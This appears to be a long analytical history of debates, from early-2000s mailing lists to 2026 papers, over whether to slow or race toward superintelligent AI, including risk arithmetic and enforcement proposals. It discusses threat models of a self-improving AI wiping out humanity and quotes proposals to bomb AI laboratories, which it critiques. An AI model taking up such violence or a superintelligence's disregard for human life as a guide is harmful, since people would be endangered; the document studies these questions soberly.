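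Yudkowsky rejected the comparison's further assumption that an unnecessary attack harms only its victims. If Leitl bombed the wrong people, the AI that could have prevented a disaster would be gone, and he might get "a planet full of people who were wiped out by grey goo" (nanomachines that copy themselves and consume everything).

Leitl assumed that the world would be safer without the laboratory, but Yudkowsky disputed this. To take invented figures, if a team's AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, but the chance without that team is 30 per cent, destroying the laboratory causes 600 million more deaths on average. If the chance without the team is 10 per cent, destroying the laboratory prevents 600 million deaths on average. Counting the fifty researchers barely changes either total.

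Leitl's quick answer to grey goo was to bomb its credible developers as well. The bombers would then have to judge two technologies correctly and find everyone working on either. More usefully, he argued for building self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, which would protect people from goo and engineered diseases, though not from a superintelligence. He also wanted "second and third and fourth opinions" before any attack. That is better than acting alone, but he accepted that some attacks would still be mistakes and that waiting too long for opinions is also a decision.

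Yudkowsky objected on moral grounds that Leitl's mistake would be deliberate murder, and that Leitl's rule would give everyone the same licence to kill. Under that rule, anyone who thought uploading was more dangerous than AI could kill the people working on uploads, and Yudkowsky could kill Leitl for slowing AI down in favour of nanotechnology.

Leitl replied that opponents of genetically modified crops could not claim such a licence, because the worst those crops could do was far below the scale he had in mind. That reply covers crops, but not a dispute between two people who each think the other's work could end the world. For that case Leitl relied on deterrence, saying that everybody was free to try and the question was whether they could. He didn't claim that he should be exempt from attack himself. Asked whether such a world would handle new technologies better than a nonviolent one,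 he said he didn't know.

Leitl's own work showed the difficulty. On 2 October he said that he was more interested in molecular circuitry than in politics, and Yudkowsky asked whether he hadn't just said that those laboratories should be bombed. Two days later Leitl conceded, jokingly, that he had walked into a trap. He compared his field to genetic engineering, which could cure a girl of leukaemia or give her Ebola. The comparison was fair, but an AI researcher could say the same. Leitl had also argued on 3 October that below a certain level of computing power even perfect software could not exceed human ability. By that reasoning, people developing much denser circuits were removing one of the main barriers to the AI he feared.

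Yudkowsky's objection has much less force against a government acting under law, since allowing a government to shut down laboratories doesn't license everyone else to do it. Leitl soon moved toward this position with his plan for the state to stop the most dangerous research temporarily. Samantha Atkins replied on 5 October that she doubted anyone could define a limited period of danger. She thought people would remain vulnerable until everyone had a secure backup copy. She didn't reject safeguards, but wanted people to try positive means first, including enough openness for researchers to notice dangerous work early. She also reminded Leitl that the dead researchers he had mentioned were a large part of humanity's hope of getting beyond its present condition.

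### Finney's assumptions and the Turing Police

On 2 October Hal Finney listed what Leitl had to assume to get from somebody evolving a self-improving AI to the end of humanity:

- The process produces an AI at all.
- The AI meets no bottleneck as it improves itself.
- The resulting superintelligence wants to wipe out humans.
- It succeeds.
- This would be a bad thing.

Decades of effort had failed to achieve the first. On the second, Finney had already raised doubts about complexity, and he added that a machine with ordinary human intelligence might contribute very little to such a difficult project. On the third, he thought an evolved AI might still turn out friendly, or might find people useful. On the fourth, he argued that "super-intelligence is not omnipotence" and that the AI would begin with physical handicaps.

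Finney gave no numbers, but if each of the first four assumptions had a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of extinction would be about 6 per cent. Such a list gives strong reason not to treat the catastrophe as certain, but little reason to ignore it, since few people would board an aircraft with a 6 per cent chance of crashing. Finney concluded that Leitl had to be "awfully sure" of himself to consider killing people on the strength of so distant a forecast. The same caution applies to a team that would launch an AI because it foresees a nanotechnology war.

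On the fifth assumption, the most provocative, Finney suggested that replacing humanity with a more aware and more intelligent form of life "may not be entirely evil", unlike losing it to mindless goo. Others in these circles went further. Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) recounted the roboticist Hans Moravec's remark that people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Samantha Atkins was appalled. She wrote that humans were already a curious, exploring form of life, and that nobody could call their destruction good without first saying what standard of good they were using. She did not oppose AI, but she told Leitl the same day that if an AI really had no use for people except as atoms, every human being should work to stop anyone from building one.

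Brian Atkins, the Institute's director, thought the argument over restraint was a waste of time. He told Leitl to look at the real world, where there were no "Turing Police" and no prospect of any. The name comes from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which such a force keeps AIs from growing too powerful. "Perhaps there should be one," Leitl answered. When Atkins asked if he was going to start an organisation to campaign for one, Leitl said he was no good at politics.

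Finney was less sure that the Turing Police would never come. He thought superhuman AI might easily take more than twenty years, and that people would grow more worried about technology in that time. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had already published a widely read warning that year about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Finney also expected AI to improve slowly and go straight into commercial products, so the public would debate the dangers long before any machine surpassed people. He thought Turing Police might well follow if the public came to fear AI more than it wanted it.

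Atkins laughed at the idea of a well-informed public. He replied that no government would outlaw intelligent software once the market for it was huge, and that none could watch "every line of code that every hacker on the planet types in", especially when people could encrypt their code.

Finney's forecast has held up well. AI took more than twenty years, it arrived through commercial products, and governments now argue about restricting it. Atkins was also right that a huge market would make a ban difficult, and his laughter was partly justified, since outsiders learn little about the models that companies keep to themselves.

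Leitl accepted part of Atkins's objection and said he had "no silver bullet". He didn't want any regulation until AI came near a dangerous level, and he warned that enforcement would soon reach a point where it did more harm than good by provoking people to rebel. He called enforcement up to that point a "nasty, violent and responsible thing to do". He thought it couldn't stop every dangerous project but would reduce their number during the riskiest years. This position is much more defensible than bombing, and he reached it within a week of the original threat.

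### Leitl's full position in June 2002

The two men clashed again in April 2001, in a thread that introduced expected-risk arithmetic into the argument. By then Leitl said he didn't care what AIs wanted if they were big, fast and growing exponentially with purposes of their own. He stated his position most fully in June 2002. In 2000 he had objected mainly to evolved AI, which the Institute had no plans to build, but now he objected to anyone building a self-improving AI of human level or above, by any method.

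Lee Corbin feared that the first team to succeed would be one that left out friendliness to save time, so he wanted to encourage careful teams. Leitl replied on 8 June that people should reduce the rate of the most dangerous experiments while they still depended on slow biological bodies and a fragile ecology. Meanwhile, they should push for technologies that made them less vulnerable. AI with the abilities of an insect or a small mammal seemed safe enough to him.

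Corbin had said that "someone somewhere will do this". Leitl answered that Corbin was treating a probability as a certainty. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody launches a disastrous AI, the total risk over thirty years is about 45 per cent. If regulation cut the yearly chance to half a per cent, the total would be about 14 per cent, so a rule that some people evade could still be worth having. But over a century, even the lower yearly chance adds up to about 39 per cent. Leitl's plan therefore depended on the dangerous period ending fairly soon.

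He also charged that a very small group would write its own idea of consensus into an AI and enforce it through "a despot proxy". Yudkowsky called this a misrepresentation. He wrote that any personal influence was undue when humanity's entire future was at stake, and that Friendly AI was meant to solve exactly that problem. He added that even a two-thirds majority of everyone on Earth might make a moral error or have no right to impose its view.

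Leitl was not persuaded and wrote, "I don't trust anybody's judgement on this." He also complained that when people wanted direct answers, Yudkowsky kept sending them to an unreadable document of more than 800 kilobytes. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't trust any human's judgement either, which was why the AI had to be more than a proxy for its programmers.

Leitl said on 9 June that this missed his point. He did not trust anyone to build such an AI, "Friendly, friendly, or no", and said Yudkowsky was free not to build one. He objected mainly to enforcement that nobody could resist, rather than to the AI's particular rules: "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil." He argued that human agreements change as people push against them, while fixed rules backed by an all-powerful enforcer would lead to stagnation. He had said the day before that the good thing about human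 consensus was that none of the players was omnipotent.

Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too, since nobody could break those. He saw little difference between making it physically impossible to shoot someone and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that prevention worked better and caused less fear. He distinguished this from interfering with people's thoughts so that they no longer wanted to shoot, which he called "entirely evil". He denied that a Friendly AI would enforce a fixed consensus. He said it would learn the process by which people improve their moral views and could weigh Leitl's objection for itself.

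Yudkowsky was right that prevention can be kinder than punishment, but the comparison with physics does little to support his case, because nobody chose the laws of physics and nobody can misuse them. Leitl's strongest point was about correcting errors. People have sometimes changed unjust laws by breaking them, and an AI that made disobedience impossible would prevent this, however good its intentions. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would recognise a good objection. This is reassuring only if the builders have already succeeded, and Leitl was worried about what would happen if they hadn't.

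### "Kindly present an alternative!"

Yudkowsky mainly demanded a plan he could compare with his own. In an internet chat, Leitl had once sketched a scenario in which a few uploads would refrain from improving themselves, scan millions of people, scatter the copies over the solar system and only then lift the restraint on self-improvement. Yudkowsky said this was far too hard. Leitl disowned the scenario as too idiotic for general discussion and asked Yudkowsky to stop describing the scans as forcible. Yudkowsky replied, "Then WHAT IS YOUR SCENARIO? Kindly present an alternative!" He also asked how long the dangerous period would last and what would end it.

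Leitl said he was "just a monkey" and had no specific scenario. He said the danger would fade gradually as people moved from biology to faster hardware, until they could face a runaway AI "in person, and as meaningful players". In the meantime, he said, one could influence the number of self-improving projects and the strength of the feedback that drove them. These are sensible aims, but Yudkowsky asked whether an act of Congress or a magic wand would achieve them.

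Yudkowsky's hardest question was how uploading could come first. He asked how a world could have enough computing power to upload millions of people without anybody using some of it to build an AI in a basement. Early in 2000, he had argued in *>H Re* that uploading needed advanced nanotechnology, which would arrive after nanoweapons, while an AI could run on a supercomputer IBM was already planning. Billy Brown had offered a partial answer in 1999, which gave a reason to prefer uploads but not to expect them sooner. He thought a lone upload was fairly safe, because brains are so tangled that many other people would be uploaded before the first one managed even a primitive improvement to its own.

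Yudkowsky also thought a slowdown would stop the wrong people. He expected it to affect nonprofit and university research before commercial research, commercial before military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. Leitl had treated enforcing a ban as a separate question for later, but Yudkowsky called it "the crux of the entire issue" and joked that one might as well vote to ban all existential risks.

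Michael Roy Ames (2002) joined in an hour later. He thought it impossible to limit such experiments when people could run them on millions of computers. He argued that power protected people better than anything else, and that gaining more of it would require more intelligence. If the good guys refused to develop AI, the bad guys would, and they probably would anyway, so he wanted a defence ready. He concluded that "'Relinquishment' = 'Suicide'" and promised to keep trying.

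Ames attacked a position that Leitl didn't hold. Leitl wanted fewer dangerous experiments for a time, and had said in 2000 that permanent relinquishment didn't work. Ames's argument also has trouble with a hard takeoff, because if the first self-improving AI decides everything, a second one can't defend anybody against it. Ames's team would then have to win the race, and racing leaves less time to make the AI safe. Defending with a second AI makes more sense in a slower takeoff, but the outside world would also have longer to react.

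Finney thought both men were being premature. He saw little evidence that AI was on a successful path, and he knew of no mainstream researchers who had endorsed Yudkowsky's plan. He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might well cause serious trouble first.

Another member, Rafal Smigrodzki, liked Leitl's idea better but feared Yudkowsky was right about its chances. He asked how many police, soldiers and laws it would take. On 13 June Leitl finally named some measures. He would make software vendors liable for insecure systems, monitor network traffic, track hardware purchases and competent AI researchers, and keep dangerous research under strict containment. He said these measures guaranteed nothing but would lower the risk without imposing an intolerable burden. He dismissed the idea that a loner could succeed without leaving traces. Bill Hibbard, another list member,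 also favoured regulation.

Smigrodzki then asked why Leitl was so angry with the Institute if he thought its efforts hopeless. Leitl said that no current project was a threat, but that the Institute's ideas needed opposition because they might inspire more capable people. If he thought such efforts had a chance, he added, "I'd use plastique, not words."

### What they left unanswered

That remark raised the problem of 2000 again. Leitl trusted nobody to decide on a launch, yet his position required somebody to decide when a project had become dangerous enough to attack. He never explained why that person's judgement would be better. His best defence was that an enforcer who is not omnipotent makes mistakes that others can correct. This holds for a wrongly refused licence but hardly for a bombing, and it fails altogether if the delay lets a worse team or a war come first. In his measures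 of 13 June, he did not explain how to reach foreign military programmes or how to get uploading finished before AI.

Yudkowsky never said how anyone outside the Institute could tell whether its AI was Friendly before it was too late to object. He declined to play "burden-of-proof tennis", pointing out that Leitl was the one proposing a new regulation. But Leitl was asking him to justify a risk to billions of people, and people who want to run dangerous experiments are ordinarily asked to justify the risk. When Leitl said that making an entity to decide humanity's future is itself a decision about that future, Yudkowsky answered only that he would exert no undue influence in making it. He held that the programmers would have no privileged position, but they would still choose when to start the AI, even if it was perfectly impartial.

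He also never reconciled his confidence that restraint would fail with his fear of restraint. In 2000 he said that no policy could change how one group would create one mind. By 2002 he was warning that attempts to slow development would hold back careful researchers more than reckless ones. If that is true, policy can change which group creates a mind first, and it would be worth looking for a policy that held back the reckless researchers instead.

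## Does slowing AI down lower the risk or raise it?

Bill Joy wanted people to give up entire fields, while Leitl wanted only to postpone the most dangerous AI experiments. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included machines as intelligent as people. He worried most that their products, such as engineered germs or tiny robots, could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy expected that small groups would soon need only knowledge to cause disasters on the same scale.

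Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. Settling other planets would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the settlers. Defensive systems, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the whole biosphere, might malfunction and attack the life around them. He saw relinquishment as the only remaining option, and described it as restricting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

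Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would have helped rogue nations and terrorists. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States survived this because it had other weapons to deter an attack. If a self-improving AI improved as fast as Yudkowsky expected, a single undetected violation could decide the outcome for everyone.

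Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, especially where forbidden work looks like ordinary commercial research. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, a code of ethics for scientists and engineers, and whistleblowers brave enough to report violations. But inspectors would have very little to look for if a small group really needs only knowledge to do such work.

In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More argued that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though those weapons are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He asked how anyone could then stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that billions of people needed. He called relinquishment a fantasy "worthy of the most blinkered hippies of the '60s", and thought coercion would make it a dystopia. Nuclear weapons did spread, but only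 nine countries have them today, far fewer than could build them.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers but not about how much to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning a broad field would push it underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build devices able to copy themselves in the natural environment, or could make every device fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. Max More accepted that such rules could at least reduce the dangers.

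Kurzweil found computer viruses somewhat reassuring because he thought they did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers did good. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to anything deadlier. However, programmers built their defences against viruses by studying successive outbreaks, which works only if people survive the first one. Fine-grained rules also require people to know which part of a technology is dangerous, and Kurzweil gave examples for nanotechnology but none for AI.

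### A 1 per cent chance of no risk

In April 2001 Leitl told the Extropians list that Joy was "right on the money", though he wanted something milder than relinquishment: "Relinquishment, shmerlinquishment, just hold the horses until we're ready." Yudkowsky replied on 30 April that people had to minimise existential risk because nobody could eliminate it, and he gave a numerical example.

Suppose that going ahead carries a 20 per cent risk of existential disaster. Restraint has a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk completely and a 99 per cent chance of failing, in which case rogue groups build AI or nanotechnology in secret, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The overall risk of restraint is then 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 per cent, nearly three times the risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky thought Joy would still choose restraint, because to Joy a 20 per cent risk and a 60 per cent risk were the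 same total disaster.

This was unfair to Joy, who had compared relinquishment with other plans and asked how large the risks were. But Yudkowsky was right that anyone proposing restraint has to account for what happens if restraint fails.

The example also shows how likely restraint must be to succeed. If p is its chance of success, f is the risk if it fails, and g is the risk of going ahead, restraint is safer when (1 − p) × f < g, or p > 1 − g/f. With Yudkowsky's figures, restraint needs more than a two-in-three chance of success.

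| Risk of going ahead | Risk if restraint fails | Restraint is safer if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% |

The 90 per cent figure comes from *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky repeated the argument six weeks later. The 50 per cent figure is the "fifty-fifty coinflip" he had given in 1999 for how superintelligences would treat humanity. If the risk is 50 per cent from going ahead and his 60 per cent after failed restraint, then restraint with a one-in-five chance of success is the safer choice. His conclusion therefore depends on the risk of going ahead being much lower than the risk after a failed attempt to stop.

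Yudkowsky made two simplifications, one that favours restraint and one that counts against it. First, he assumed that successful restraint leaves no risk at all. If it leaves a background risk b from other causes, p must exceed (f − g)/(f − b), so a background risk of 10 per cent raises the first row's threshold from 67 to 80 per cent. Second, he assumed that restraint either succeeds completely or fails. Leitl wanted a delay that would end once people were better prepared, and the example omits outcomes such as a launch ten years later at half the risk.

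Leitl asked whether holding back was too much to ask. Yudkowsky answered that it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down lowered risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it raised risk. Yudkowsky had given reasons for the gap between 20 and 60 per cent, most fully in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, but had not measured either number.

### Who would stop first?

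In 2001 Yudkowsky was already arguing, as he later did against Leitl, that restraint would stop careful builders before reckless ones. He thought a ban would also hide the remaining projects and keep academics from spreading ideas about safety. Meanwhile, computers would keep improving, putting AI within reach of disobedient countries, then factions, then a lone hacker.

The state of the industry supports his view of what would happen if one company or country stopped alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have public models of similar ability, and all three publish policies for catastrophic risks. If any of them stopped, the others would pull ahead within months. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers could take the lead fairly soon, although it isn't obvious that they would be less careful.

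Training the best models takes huge data centres, so no lone hacker is close to the leading developers. If all of those developers halted, rogue groups would still be far behind, at least at first. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against one developer halting alone, but much weaker against all of them halting together.

He did not believe that people could all agree to stop. He objected to Joy repeatedly writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies, because humanity had no such unity. He thought it would be easier for humanity to agree to end world hunger than to agree not to develop AI. As a test, he challenged anyone who wanted to stop the growth of computing power to rid the world of nuclear weapons first.

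Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, answered this kind of pessimism in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She listed technologies that people had held back despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and some vaccine research. The main restraints were regulation, professional norms and public dislike, and none of these cases required humanity to unite.

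These examples show that people don't always build a valuable technology as soon as they can, but they are easier cases than AI. A country that refuses to clone people loses almost nothing to one that allows it, whereas a country that gives up advanced AI could lose a great deal of wealth and military power. Yudkowsky conceded in 2001 that a backlash might keep cloning rare and secretive, and nobody has since shown that they have cloned a person. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did announce the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, and a court sent him to prison. A taboo can survive an occasional violation if the harm is limited and the authorities can punish the violator afterwards, but it offers much less protection against a hard takeoff.

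### More computing power, less need for genius

Yudkowsky imagined a graph with a line representing the intelligence needed to create AI. The line starts far above any human and sinks slowly as computers improve. Peaks below it represent the best AI projects. When the line touches the highest peak, the most brilliant team creates AI. If something holds that team back while computers keep improving, the line keeps sinking until any good programmer can create AI. Eventually people might create it by accident.

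He thought that making an AI Friendly depended on understanding, which faster computers would not supply. He expected that at first, anyone clever enough to build an AI would probably also be clever enough to make it Friendly, but that this would later stop being true. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive shortly after computers first became powerful enough for it.

Yudkowsky was most worried about a time when computing power became overabundant. Evolutionary methods would then work as well as careful design, and Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would finish first. Under those conditions, he wrote, humanity might come through with "ten competing first-rank AI projects—but not a hundred". Suppose that each project independently has a 95 per cent chance of being careful enough, and that one careless project is fatal. The chance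 that every project is careful enough would be about 60 per cent with ten projects, but only 0.6 per cent with a hundred. Yudkowsky used this danger as a reason to finish early, but it is an equally good reason to keep the number of projects small, which is a form of restraint.

Much of this forecast has held up. In 2001 he guessed that the world's networked computing power was doubling every nine months, and thought this was, if anything, too cautious. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. In September it had estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost less than $6,000 in two years. That estimate covers the cost of using a model, not building one, so it is better evidence of how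 fast an existing ability spreads than of how soon a newcomer could match the leaders.

Developers also use methods closer to his evolutionary case than to the careful design he hoped for. They automatically adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until it performs well, and they understand only part of the result. The number of leading projects is still much closer to ten than to a hundred.

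His assumption that computing power would keep growing even if AI research slowed is weaker now. It made sense when most people bought computers for other purposes, but AI companies now drive the demand for the most advanced chips, so a long halt would probably discourage people from making them. It would also slow the research on better algorithms that helps make each ability cheaper. Chips and algorithms would therefore probably improve more slowly during a halt than in 2026, though work on both might well continue.

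The argument also has a gap, because more time might make Friendliness easier even if faster computers do not. Yudkowsky was surely right that delaying research on Friendly AI would not help to develop Friendliness, but people who want to delay the launch usually want that research to continue in the meantime. Whether delay lowers the risk then depends on whether people learn to make AI safe more quickly than better computers make it easy to build.

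Researchers have recently tried to model this race between safety research and computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the risk of moving to more capable systems from the risk posed by existing ones. A pause stops only the first. An extra month of research lowers the total risk if it removes more future risk than existing systems create in that month. With invented numbers, if the rest of development carries a 30 per cent risk and a month's research reduces it by a fiftieth, the month removes 0.6 percentage points. The pause then lowers the total risk if existing systems pose a 0.1 per cent risk over the month, but raises it if they pose a 1 per cent risk. The case for pausing is weaker if a laboratory gains computing power during the pause, because it can then move through the dangerous stages faster.

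The same growth makes a joint pause harder to sustain. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader when the pause begins, but only about 5.7 months after two years in which everyone complies. Anyone trying to stop a cheat would then have less than half as long to react. For a proposed three-year pause, the last workable review date in the model is at about month 19. An unrestrained race, however, has an 80 per cent chance of ending in global catastrophe in the same model. That figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but if they hold, the best response to the shrinking catch-up time is to review the pause earlier, because racing would be far worse.

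### Would Friendly AI make nanotechnology safer?

Yudkowsky's remaining reason for hurry was that if both AI and nanotechnology were coming, it was better to face AI first. He thought an AI, unlike a toaster or a nanomachine, could have a conscience and object to its owner's purpose for it. A Friendly AI working in nanotechnology would gladly develop defences and refuse to develop weapons, while safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe.

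This is a good argument about order, but it supports speed only if nanotechnology would arrive soon after AI. Joy thought molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, would probably become possible within twenty years. Yudkowsky expected a nanotechnology war even sooner. As of 2026 nobody has built an assembler, so AI would very probably have come first even if its developers had taken another decade. This mistake matters a great deal to the 2001 calculation, because the prospect of nanotechnology arriving first was one of the main reasons failed restraint looked so much worse than going ahead.

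Engineered diseases are now a more immediate worry than self-copying nanomachines. A trustworthy AI might help people defend against such diseases too, but AI can also help somebody design one. Whether speed helps therefore depends on whether developers can make AI trustworthy before other people use it, or something like it, for harm, and not just on which technology comes first.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

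Nick Bostrom has shifted the argument from nanotechnology to deaths from ageing and disease. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from these causes, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching one to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

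In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it still increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

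Bostrom then asks how long to wait while research makes the launch safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces that risk. Life expectancy is highest after a delay of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or with no delay if the result is negative. Yudkowsky's 20 per cent makes a convenient starting risk. If research reduces it by 1 per cent of its current value each year, the best delay is zero, because waiting achieves too little. A 10 per cent yearly reduction justifies a delay of about eight months, and a 50 per cent reduction about two and a half years. At 90 per cent the best delay falls again, to about fifteen months, because the research finishes most of its work so quickly.

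Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers can test the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before putting the system into full use. In 2001, Yudkowsky allowed for something similar, a "controlled ascent" in which an AI's final rise is slow enough for people to check it, but he wanted this to be short compared with the project's lead over its rivals. Bostrom thinks current leads are a few months, so a pause by one developer alone would have to be short.

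Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous people or covert government programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making the advance more explosive when it ended. An early pause that appeared pointless could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. The first two dangers closely resemble Yudkowsky's arguments of 2001. But Bostrom does not cite *Creating Friendly AI*, and the two men had moved in the same circles for years, so the resemblance doesn't show who influenced whom.

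Critics mostly objected to the decision to count only existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argued that this leaves out everyone who might live later, and that most people would never accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a chance of living a thousand years. He also complained that Bostrom had not mentioned consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that the ethical assumption determines the answer in advance, because a model in which only existing people count and only AI can save them from dying will naturally favor gambling on AI.

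Bostrom answered that he thought this moral view was worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that he wasn't presenting it as the correct one. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had planned to analyse existential risk too but had set that analysis aside.

The best delay is much longer if the aim is instead to maximise humanity's chance of surviving. If everything except AI carries a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and the 20 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent yearly reduction stay the same, the best delay is about 29 years instead of eight months. This is because a year of waiting exposes humanity to a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, rather than exposing each person to a 2.5 per cent risk of death. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight years. These figures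 assume that safety research can keep up the same pace for decades, which Bostrom doubts. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which presents an earlier model of this kind, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that people who valued mainly their own survival should accept more.

The 97 per cent limit is hard to accept even for people who care only about the living. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the expected fraction of the population that dies. Under his simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 96 per cent of people if the other 4 per cent each lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would say this improves everybody's prospects. The objection is weaker when everyone shares the risk equally, but it shows that average life expectancy leaves out a lot of what people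 care about.

Bostrom has a good reply to anyone who assumes that delaying AI does no harm. But in his models, existing people would lose much less by waiting if other medical research, the main alternative to AI, greatly reduced deaths from ageing. One commenter complained that he had treated this possibility as a side issue, and Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay.

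### The debate of January 2026

In his online debate with Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky on 9 January 2026, More relied on the same point about ageing. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. According to Mindplex, he would call the result a success if humanity survived, even if the policy started a conventional war.

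Yudkowsky argued that current AI systems are "black boxes", because nobody can inspect them well enough to know why they act as they do. His trust in AI in 1999 had depended on being able to read its source code. Other participants replied that developers might use today's systems to build a more transparent kind of AI. That is possible, but developers would be relying on an opaque system to design the one that people are supposed to trust.

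The others also preferred several imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for near-perfect safety. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous failure in ten, and their misses are independent, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. If all three have the same weakness, one in ten gets through. A superintelligence looking for a way past them would make the second case more likely. Layered safeguards are much more convincing for weaker systems, whose failures leave people time to repair the damage.

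One participant in the 2026 debate cited "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Yudkowsky had used a very similar idea, his sinking line, as a reason to hurry in 2001. In 2026 it served as an argument for caution, and others responded by proposing a "technological immune system" of vaccines and other defences, much as Kurzweil had answered Joy.

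Yudkowsky could change his position without changing the arithmetic. If going ahead is almost certain to kill everyone, failed restraint can hardly be worse, and even a small chance of success makes restraint the safer choice. In the same calculation, More would put the risk of death under successful restraint close to 100 per cent for people alive today, because they will all grow old. Both claims could be true, in which case everyone now alive would die with or without AI, and the reason for restraint would be the people who could still be born.

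## How could restraint be enforced?

A plan to slow AI down works only if somebody can make developers comply. In June 2002 Leitl suggested a few measures, such as tracking hardware purchases, but a year later Yudkowsky said he had never heard anyone propose a specific regulation. By then he was arguing with Bill Hibbard, who wrote software for displaying scientific data and wanted governments to regulate AI.

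Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that the Singularity Institute had overlooked politics. He expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, and thought many would want to benefit everyone. But wealthy organisations would hire those researchers or buy their work, and governments might seize the work. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and the owners would decide what the AIs valued, with companies choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power. He concluded that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could protect everyone else, as with cars, household chemicals and pollution.

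Hibbard foresaw the industry of 2026 fairly well. A handful of very rich companies train the leading models in data centres that cost billions of dollars. His remedy is harder to judge, because he expected governments to misuse AI too and relied on voters to stop them.

The next day Yudkowsky answered that there was "nothing to fight over". He feared accidents more than selfishness. He argued that someone who knew how to give an AI any values at all would also know how to give it values that represented all of humanity. In his view, anyone who preferred profit or power understood too little to build such an AI on purpose, though with enough computing power they might produce one by brute force and destroy the world. He replied "I am not for sale at any price" to the worry that rich organisations would buy the key ideas.

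That settled the matter for one researcher. His wider argument depends on the idea that deep technical understanding makes people generous, which the history of weapons research gives little reason to believe. His fear of brute force is also a reason to control the largest computers, as Hibbard wanted.

Yudkowsky listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered on 11 May.

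| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term"; intelligence means understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same kind of AI | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones |
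| No AI improves itself explosively, and no single AI comes first | He had not said this, and his book discussed how AIs would evolve |
| Giving an AI any chosen morality is easy | He had never said it was easy |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | People already expect officials to do this for nuclear power |
| Officials can understand the design choices over which society and developers disagree, and those choices matter more than the developers' greater competence | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

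Ben Goertzel thought the underlying disagreement was about speed. Hibbard expected a slow rise, with years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He accepted that regulation would come too late if the rise happened too fast for the public to react.

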